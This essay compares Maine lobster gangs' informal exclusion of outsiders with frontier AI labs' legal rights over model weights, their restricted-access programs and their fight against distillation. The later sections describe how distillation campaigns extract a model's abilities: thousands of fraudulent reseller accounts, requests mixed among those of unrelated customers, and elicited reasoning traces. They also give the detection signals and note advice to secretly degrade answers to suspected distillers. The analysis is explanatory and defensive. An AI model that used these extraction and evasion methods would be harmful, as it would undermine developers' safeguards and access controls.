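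By the summer of 1998, all seven zones had passed limits of 600 or 800 traps, although a former legislator told Acheson that the law allowing these votes was "designed to fail" because lobstermen would never vote to reduce their own fishing. Acheson and colleagues explain that the limits passed because most fishermen had small or medium-sized operations and were tired of a few "hogs" taking too much of the catch. Many people also feared that an interstate commission would impose a limit if they did not.

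The votes caused new quarrels. The trap limits forced the biggest operators to give up traps but let everyone else add them, and the total number in the water rose. Four fishermen in one zone sued the state, and a judge struck down the zone's 600-trap limit because the council had broken its own bylaws by holding two votes within two years. The big operators then pushed for limits on newcomers. In 1999 the legislature allowed each zone to tie new licenses to departures, for example by admitting one person for every two who left. By 2017 six of the seven zones had limited entry.

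These limits made the lines between zones much more important. Officials had drawn the lines to follow the boundaries that the gangs already defended, and expected little trouble. But some lines allegedly cut through grounds that people from both sides had always fished. This hardly mattered while both sides had the same rules. Once a zone limited entry, it needed a way to keep outsiders from crossing over, so a new rule allowed a fisherman to put at most 49 percent of his traps in another zone. Men who fished across the line in winter were furious. People also began to claim as "traditional" boundaries that gave them more of the good bottom, according to *Capturing the Commons*. The state eventually set up buffer zones where both sides could fish, much like the mixed grounds that had emerged after gangs cut each other's traps.

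The harbor gangs kept their informal territories within the zones, so a newcomer could now face both a legal barrier and an informal one. The legal barrier depends on the government. Acheson and colleagues warned that an unsympathetic commissioner could end the zone system and that federal agencies could overwhelm it. Legal control has also brought closer policing of the lobstermen themselves. In the trap-limit case that Martin described, officials used hidden tracking devices.

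### When insiders stop obeying

Acheson's account of the gangs became famous well beyond anthropology. Brewer, who revisited Acheson's study, credits the 1988 book with introducing thousands of readers to the theory of common property. Legal scholars used it as evidence that people can create working property rights without the state. They generally thought the main danger came from outsiders.

Avi Perry argues in a law journal comment on the lobster fishery that insiders can be as dangerous to the system as outsiders. Under unusual financial stress, even members of a close group may stop following its rules, and the state then has to step in. If so, informal property may work only when members are not under that kind of stress.

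Lobstermen had reason to worry about money. Wiber (2017), writing about the Canadian Maritimes, notes that lobster prices fell steeply after the 2008 financial crisis and that coastal communities were vulnerable because they depended so heavily on lobster. In Maine, the price to fishermen once dropped from $6.50 to $2.60 a pound while fuel and equipment grew more expensive, according to Brown Political Review. The magazine also describes a trap war between Deer Isle and Mount Desert Island that involved 15 lobstermen and cost about $350,000 in lost and damaged gear.

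It is hard to tell from such cases whether poverty turned neighbors against each other or made them defend their boundary more fiercely against outsiders. Only the first would support Perry, who admits that the record is too thin to prove a general breakdown.

An earlier crisis had a different result. Catches collapsed in 1919, prices were low in the following years, and nearly a third of Maine's lobstermen left the industry between 1928 and 1932. Waring and Acheson think the hardship helped pass a 1933 law protecting both small and very large lobsters, after almost three decades of disagreement. Hard times can therefore make people accept stricter rules as well as break old ones. But the state enforced these rules, which fits Perry's view that informal restraint is not enough when people are desperate.

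Perry's concern also applies to a closed group of labs. A lab running out of money might sell access to a customer the group had agreed to refuse, or spend less on guarding its weights. The other labs might not find out until much later.

### Close-knit groups

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson proposed that close-knit groups tend to develop informal rules that maximize their members' total welfare in their everyday dealings. He called a group close-knit if its members all have some power over one another and news about who has behaved badly travels easily.

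A harbor gang fits the description well because its members talk constantly, recognize each other's buoys and leave hundreds of traps where anyone can reach them. Ellickson would predict the higher incomes on defended grounds. His theory does not count the losses of people outside the group, so a gang's harsh treatment of outsiders does not contradict it.

The trap race is a more serious problem for the theory. Most lobstermen thought some limit would benefit everyone, but most gangs could not agree on one until the state gave them a way to vote. They could cooperate against an outsider because each member gained from keeping him out, whereas a trap limit would have taken traps away from some members, often the most successful and influential. Labs may likewise find it easier to agree to keep out an outsider than to agree on a rule that takes away the leading lab's advantage.

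### What the government has to tolerate

In 1990 Elinor Ostrom listed eight design principles she had found in lasting systems for managing shared resources. The lobster fishery meets some of them better than others.

| Ostrom's principle | The record in Maine |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Strong on islands; weaker on the mainland, where outer grounds became mixed |
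| Rules that suit local conditions | Good within harbors; a single trap limit failed because 600 traps was a lot in the east and very few in Casco Bay |
| Users help to make the rules | Informal meetings on some islands, and zone votes after 1995 |
| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Strong, because lobstermen watch each other's buoys as they work |
| Graduated sanctions | Warnings usually come before cut traps |
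| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Weak; rejected newcomers have no appeal, and harbors often settled boundaries by destroying gear |
| Governments let users organize | Officials tolerated the territories but not the trap-cutting |
| Small groups nested in larger ones | Little until 1995, when the state created the zone councils |

The seventh principle matters most to a group that has no legal right to exclude anyone. Acheson and colleagues report that Maine officials all knew about the territories and tolerated them as long as violence and damage stayed small and did not come to public attention. If somebody reported a violation, the state prosecuted the culprits, whatever the local tradition. The gangs could therefore keep their boundaries only if they enforced them quietly. A few large AI companies that agreed to refuse certain customers could hardly escape notice as easily as a fisherman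 cutting trap lines in the fog.

The shooting on Matinicus ended that tolerance for a time. Brown Political Review dates it to July 9, 2009, but Hansen's more detailed account has July 20. Prosecutors charged the gunman, the father-in-law of the rejected lobsterman Alan Miller, and a jury later acquitted him. Several people filed civil lawsuits. Islanders had frightened off other fishermen for generations, but now the state stopped everyone from lobstering in the island's waters for two weeks at the height of the season. Saunders (2011), in *A Sea Change Off the Coast of Maine*, considers the closure extraordinary because it punished a whole community for one person's act, but understandable because the whole community had been involved in the dispute.

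Some of them then asked the government for a subzone of their own, which would have given their customary boundary legal force. "If we lose control of who fishes the bottom, then we lose the town," said Clay Philbrook, an island lobsterman. Saunders supported the idea and proposed that the law recognize such communities' rights as a kind of cultural property, through zoning or a special statute. Recognition would have spared the islanders from cutting traps, but the state would also have been backing their exclusion of people like Miller, who had a license and a house on the island. Waring and Acheson's 2017 timeline of the fishery includes the zones at Swans Island and Monhegan but none at Matinicus.

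## What legal rights do AI labs have over their weights?

The Matinicus islanders asked for a subzone because they had no legal right to keep other license holders out. An AI lab has stronger legal rights, since it can sue an employee who copies its weights, and the employee may also go to prison. But the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, so it gives the lab much less help against people who get a copy without breaking in or breaking a promise.

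Four cases show the extent of a lab's rights: an employee copies the weights, a customer distills the model, a stranger downloads a leaked copy, and a foreign intelligence agency steals the weights. American law matters most because the labs with the most capable closed models are American.

### Copyright

Copyright would be the most useful right for a lab because it binds everyone, including people who never dealt with the lab. As of mid-2026, no US court had directly ruled that copyright protects weights, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls such protection unlikely. US copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and training method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers.

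*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compares training a model with prompting one. The US Copyright Office treats a prompt like instructions to a commissioned artist, so the person who writes it is not the author of the resulting picture. People who select training data control the weights no more closely than a prompter controls the picture. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a long procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

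A lab could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody can read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from a program somebody wrote, whereas weights are not. The lab might instead call its weights a compressed database of training data, but that argument could help the writers and artists who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work.

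Labs would probably do no better in Europe. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes that a trained model qualifies for neither copyright nor the EU's special database right. The United Kingdom has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, but Skadden's *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government proposed ending this protection.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

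### Trade secrets

Weights fit trade secret law much better. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The lab does not have to register the weights or show that a person wrote them, and protection lasts as long as they stay secret. Reasonable measures usually include tiered access, encryption, monitoring and confidentiality agreements, so a lab that guards its weights carelessly could have no trade secret claim if they are stolen.

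Trade secret law protects weights only against people who obtain or use them improperly. The standard case is an employee who copies the weights. His next employer is also liable if it knows, or has reason to know, where they came from, and a court can order both to stop using the weights and pay damages. But anyone may discover a secret independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. A customer who distills a model could argue that he was only reverse engineering it. Henderson and Lemley think it is unclear whether training on a model's outputs counts as reverse engineering.

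Trade secret protection can also end suddenly. In 1999 a program for decrypting DVDs spread across the internet, and the body that licensed the encryption sued people who had posted the program. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the program was already on hundreds of websites by the time of the lawsuit and so was probably no longer a secret. Leaked weights could spread as widely and lose their protection within days. The lab could still sue the person who leaked them, but would have little claim against a stranger who downloaded them a month later.

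### Terms of service

Labs mostly rely on contracts to stop distillation. Their terms of service typically forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, and US courts usually enforce online terms if the customer had fair notice of them.

The federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Breach of contract is a state-law claim, and courts disagree about when the Act preempts it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that restricted commercial use of a database, even though copyright did not cover the data. The court reasoned that a contract affects only the people who agree to it.

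The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, when it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated the claim as an attempt to control copying through a contract. A lab that sued over distillation would be in a similar position, because labs generally disclaim ownership of what their models write.

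Labs also have a reason not to sue over distillation, because they train their own models on text scraped from other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms. A lab that won such a case might later have to defend itself against the same argument. Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024 that no developer had yet asked a court for damages or an injunction under its own terms of use. They expected bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating someone, to be easier to enforce than bans on competing with the developer.

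Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a million of the model's answers online, a rival that has no contract with the lab can train on them. The lab's most dependable remedy is to close the customer's account, which it can do without going to court.

### Hacking and theft

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. Many courts once applied it to anyone who broke a website's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, the Supreme Court narrowed the law, holding that people who may use a system do not commit this crime by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Act still covers a hacker who breaks into a lab's servers, but probably not a customer who distills a model through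 an ordinary account, or an engineer who misuses weights her job already lets her open.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers an engineer who steals a lab's weights. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. The maximum is 15 years for economic espionage, in which the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

Prosecutors used both sections against Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took files about the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train and run large models. The files did not include weights. For about a year from the spring of 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded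 them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway in January 2026, on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. If courts treat weights the same way, prosecutors could charge a thief who has not yet run the model.

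In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts against Ding but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. The problem was proving Ding's intent at the time of the theft. At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors relied on Ding's plans in September and October 2023 to work with Chinese state bodies. But he had finished uploading the files in April 2023, and Chhabria found it very hard to infer his intent then from his actions that fall.

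On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction.

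Prosecutors have proved a link to a foreign state in other cases. The Second Circuit (2024) upheld the conviction of another engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. But an employee who copies weights first and looks for a buyer later may well face only the lesser charge.

### When the copy is abroad or public

The table shows what a lab or a US prosecutor could probably do in each case. The weights are still secret in every row except the third, where they have already leaked.

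| | Copyright | Trade secret law | Contract | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An employee copies the weights** | Little | Strong claim against him and a buyer who knows | Breach of his confidentiality agreement | Theft; espionage if he meant to benefit a foreign state |
| **A customer distills the model** | Little, since outputs are probably unprotected too | Doubtful, because reverse engineering is lawful | Breach of terms, if the court enforces them | Little, unless he breaks in |
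| **A stranger downloads a leaked copy** | Little | Possible at first, gone once the copy is widespread | None, since he agreed to nothing | Little |
| **A foreign agency steals the weights** | Little | A good claim, but probably no court that can hear it | None | Charges against individual officers, who are unlikely to stand trial |

US copyright law generally doesn't apply to conduct abroad, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act does if part of the wrongdoing takes place in the United States. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago let Motorola recover damages for worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's stolen files, because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. Such a judgment can hurt a company with American customers or assets, but it has little effect on a company without them and even less on a spy agency.

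Foreign state-owned companies are hard to prosecute for stealing trade secrets. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited DuPont employees to steal the company's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and sold it to China's state-owned Pangang Group under contracts worth about $28 million. Liew went to prison for 15 years. The Pangang companies spent years arguing that prosecutors had not served the summonses properly and that they shared China's immunity from prosecution. They lost the immunity argument twice on appeal, in 2021 and 2025. A week into the trial in July 2026, the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* says criminal prosecution is often the hardest way to get a result against a foreign competitor.

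The government can also punish foreign companies without a trial. In October 2026 it sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and four Chinese entities connected to the start-up program that invested in it. It acted under a 2023 law against foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in these companies or buy significant amounts of their debt. Such sanctions could discourage investors from backing a thief, but they would not recover a stolen file, and a lab cannot impose them itself.

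### Acting as a group

Each lab holds its rights separately. If several labs agree to keep someone out together, they may break competition law.

A company acting alone can usually choose its customers. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are more suspicious when a company makes access conditional on a promise not to compete. Agreements between rivals are riskier still, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic violation is a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. The victim can sue for three times its losses.

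In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild that worked much like a harbor gang. Cheaper manufacturers were copying their dresses, and neither patents nor copyright stopped them. Guild members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked the copies, and some 12,000 retailers signed up to cooperate. The guild sent shoppers to inspect the stores, held its own hearings and fined members who sold to a banned shop. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC*. The Court objected to the guild's private tribunals as well as its boycott, and held that the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying had been illegal.

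Arguing that a boycott protects the public may not help a group of labs much. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Since 1985 courts have automatically condemned boycotts mainly when the members have market power or control something that competitors need, and the leading labs might well meet that test. In other cases courts weigh the boycott's effects on competition. A joint rule against customers who use stolen identities would probably survive, but a rule against serving any company that publishes its weights would be much harder to defend.

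Labs are safer if they share facts and each decides what to do. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn each other about contractors who were ordering cement under false pretenses, since each maker remained free to sell to them. Labs could likewise exchange the account details and request patterns that suggest distillation, as long as they left out prices and product plans and did not agree on a response. A shared security standard is also fairly safe if any lab can adopt it.

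Antitrust law does not appear to have an exemption specifically for AI security. The closest is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. That exemption would cover sharing information about an attempt to hack into a lab and steal its weights, but it may not cover distillation, because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Congress also let the Act lapse for several weeks in the fall of 2025 and then extended it only temporarily, so labs could not rely on it for a lasting arrangement.

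In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify how far AI labs may coordinate on safety under antitrust law, a more modest request than an exemption from it. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Labs that relied on this defense would no longer be excluding people informally, because the government would be sponsoring their agreement.

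A lab has rights over its weights that American courts will enforce, whereas a lobsterman has no title to his fishing ground and commits a crime when he cuts a stranger's traps to defend it. But the lab may not punish a thief itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims, so a lab that broke into a thief's server to delete its own weights could face prosecution. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to permit limited "hacking back", but neither passed. Those bills would have let a victim destroy data on someone else's computer only if the data was its own, and a thief could have made another copy by then.

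## Do the leading labs already exclude outsiders as a group?

A lab can decide whom to serve, though it is not allowed to break into a thief's computer. During 2026 the leading American labs became much more selective about who could use their most dangerous models. But each lab picks its own customers, and the labs cooperate mostly by warning each other about companies that get in under false names.

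### Who gets the strongest models

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos series of models. In April 2026 the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that everyone had missed for 27 years. A criminal could use the same ability to break into a bank or a hospital, so Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Google was a partner even though it competes with Anthropic, but OpenAI was not on the published list.

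In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet the company's security requirements, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it looked for organizations whose code would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from US-friendly countries such as Japan, Germany and Australia, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too. Organizations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now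 cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

In October Anthropic turned this into an application process with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | About two days |
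| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on one's own systems, to test them | Organizations | Up to 75 | About two weeks, or longer when demand is high |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | No target, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants have to prove their identity and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access, for example, can show an industry accreditation or, if it has none, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

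Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in areas such as hacking and biology. A vetted security team and an ordinary subscriber therefore query the same model, and Anthropic decides how much of its ability each can use.

OpenAI has a similar system, in which it vets security researchers and gives them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Google also opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*), when most people still could not use it. A selective release does not always mean the lab considers the model dangerous, since companies also try new products on a few customers.

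Anthropic does not always decide who can use its models. On June 12, three days after it announced Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to get a license before giving any foreign person access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

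No lab is known to have handed over weights through any of these programs. Glasswing partners reach Mythos through Anthropic's service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Like ordinary subscribers, they are only authorized users. OpenAI did hand over o3's weights, but to Los Alamos, a government laboratory.

Some rules exclude people regardless of what they plan to do. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and gives national security as the reason. This resembles the demand on Matinicus that everyone who fished there live on the island all year, because in both cases the applicant's good behavior makes no difference. Anthropic's rule is easier to evade, however, since a customer can open an account under another name but a lobsterman cannot easily pretend to live on Matinicus.

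### Customers under false names

Distillation is the best test of whether the labs can enforce exclusion, because companies that the labs refuse to serve have a strong reason to train on their models' answers anyway. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a model from OpenAI's outputs, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Google mentioned one attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

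Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. The three companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using other software. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade responses, both of which are useful for training another model.

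The companies bought access from resellers that control large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes any single account look fairly ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic says the sign of a campaign is hundreds of accounts sending slight variations of the same request, tens of thousands of times in all.

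Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment details and other data attached to the requests. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched that company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. This evidence is plausible and more specific than what Sacks offered. But Anthropic published only a description of it, so nobody outside the company can check the match. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation.

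It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls DeepSeek's share negligible for training a large model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model, was only about 20 billion tokens. Even so, the article says distillation was probably not crucial. The best models now learn much of what they can do by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and improves from its own attempts. A company needs its own chips for this and cannot substitute another model's answers.

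### What the labs tell each other

Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical signs of distillation to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The article relied on unnamed sources.

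The information sharing that Bloomberg describes, which the leading labs use to detect distillation, is the clearest known example of them defending themselves as a group. A reseller that spreads its requests over several labs may send too few to any one of them to be noticed, but labs that compare records can connect the accounts. The arrangement is limited, though, because each lab still decides whose account to close. Deciding separately is also legally safer, given how courts treat rivals who agree on whom to refuse.

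Later in April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The White House planned to share what it knew with American labs and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments, TechRadar reported. The Lawfare article doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese labs.

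### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was the "critical core" of how the companies developed models, and listed American models that each company had used.

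The agencies' list for DeepSeek does not fit the dates they give. They say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. By their own account R1 came out in early 2025, and V3 had come out in December 2024. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended.

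The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept those names for updates such as R1-0528, which Mowshowitz discusses in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. Those versions could have learned from models that the first R1 could not. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still be too late for a campaign that ended in mid-2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, or the agencies treated several campaigns as one. DeepSeek may well have distilled American models, but the lists are too imprecise to show which model learned from which.

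The list for Moonshot has a different problem. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without a false account because OpenAI publishes the weights. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and went offline three days later, and the order against it stood until the end of the month. Kimi K3 was out by late July, according to the blogger ignacyr (2026). Moonshot would have had to work very quickly, but this is not impossible. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

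SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies also present no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the companies, and say only that the government was "likely" aware. In the comparison with Maine, a company distilling for its own profit is more like a lobsterman from the next harbor than a foreign navy. The agencies also repeat some of the labs' own findings, including MiniMax's quick switch, so their advisory is only partly independent confirmation of Anthropic's earlier claims. They infer the importance of distillation from its scale, but a large number of requests does not show how much a model improved.

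TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) quotes Chinese state media responding similarly to the news of the labs' cooperation in April, describing it as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress". Later in September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

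The American labs are open to a similar charge. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the labs face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission.

### Signs that the measures worked

The largest known campaign against Anthropic began after the labs had started to cooperate. In a letter dated June 10 that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond. The total was higher than that of all three earlier companies combined, even though Anthropic had by then improved its detection and tightened its checks on new accounts. The average account made about 26 exchanges a day, which again would not look strange by itself.

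*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of U.S. Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. A rising count can also mean that Anthropic has become better at detecting distillation.

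Better evidence would be the number of requests the labs blocked, or a rise in what resellers charge for access. The labs have not published such figures. Anthropic reports that it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but it also says that when it bans one account, a new one takes its place.

The gap between American and Chinese models has not obviously widened either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests of what models can do. By SCSP's reading of the index, the best Chinese model was about nine points behind the best American one in November 2025. A later comparison scores Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, so we can't tell from these scores how much distillation contributed.

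Several observers think the labs can only slow distillation. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that preventing it entirely may be impossible. Interconnects makes a similar judgment. It adds that a lab could gain more control by keeping its best models inside its own products, but that no leading lab is likely to stop selling API access. Even if the labs closed every false account, a company could buy records of other people's conversations with the models.

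Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover large-scale distillation when Anthropic accused Alibaba of it in June. Anthropic has therefore asked the government for more help.

### The labs and a harbor compared

| | Harbor gang | Leading labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Admission** | Members decide together, by unwritten rules that they can change | Each lab decides alone, or with the US government, and may publish its criteria |
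| **Boundary** | A line around ground that all members fish | Each lab bars certain regions, owners and uses |
| **Detection** | Any member can recognize a strange buoy | Each lab searches its own records and shares some of what it finds |
| **Warning** | A knot on the buoy or a note in a bottle | Often none, and the agencies advise secretly weakening answers |
| **Sanction** | Cut traps | Closed accounts |
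| **Members who break ranks** | The others can withhold news and help, or cut the member's gear | No known joint penalty |

Labs handle admission better than harbors in one respect, because an applicant to Anthropic's program can read the conditions and apply again. But a harbor gang's acceptance covers its whole territory, whereas Anthropic's decision to accept or refuse an applicant does not bind OpenAI.

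The boundary is also vaguer than an island's. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes how hard it can be to tell when a customer has broken the terms against building competing models. A researcher might use GPT to write examples for a small program that turns PDFs into text, use that program to prepare a much larger set of documents, and then train a new model on them. It is debatable whether the new model is a distillation of GPT. Interconnects also notes that smaller developers had long worried about these terms, but that no lab took action against those developers. A lobsterman who had set traps across a line for years without losing any would probably conclude that nobody cared about the line.

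Harbor gangs warn an intruder by tying a half hitch around his buoy, which gives him time to leave before he loses anything. The three agencies advise labs to do nearly the opposite and secretly reduce the quality of their answers to suspected distillers, for example by giving shallower reasoning. Distillers who knew about this would move to another account. Worse answers could also spoil a rival's training data, which closing an account cannot do. But a lab may suspect the wrong customer. A company that sends millions of honest requests could receive worse answers and never learn why, so it could not complain or correct the mistake.

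Members of a harbor gang also have a simpler interest in catching intruders, because intruders earn them nothing. A distiller pays for its access, through subscriptions or a reseller, so the lab and the cloud company earn money from the account until they close it. This may make some companies slower to look for distillers, though there is no direct evidence that it has.

The group's membership is uncertain too. The agencies want labs, cloud platforms and resellers of access to combine their records. SecureWorld objects that competing labs have no established way to do this and that the agencies did not say who should organize it. Three labs can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg did not name xAI, whose Grok models were among the targets, as part of that exchange. A distiller could turn to whichever company shares the least.

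### When a lab publishes its weights

A lobsterman can weaken his gang's hold on its territory by tolerating a friend's traps there. A lab can weaken its group's exclusion more, without letting anyone into its own systems, by publishing the weights of a model that can do what the other labs restrict. Outsiders then no longer need accounts with any of them.

American labs also publish weights. OpenAI, which belongs to the group that shares warnings about distillation, released the gpt-oss models. Thinking Machines released Inkling with open weights in July 2026. According to ignacyr's blog, people celebrated Inkling as the best open-weight model from the United States, but Kimi K3 came out a day later and drew attention away from it.

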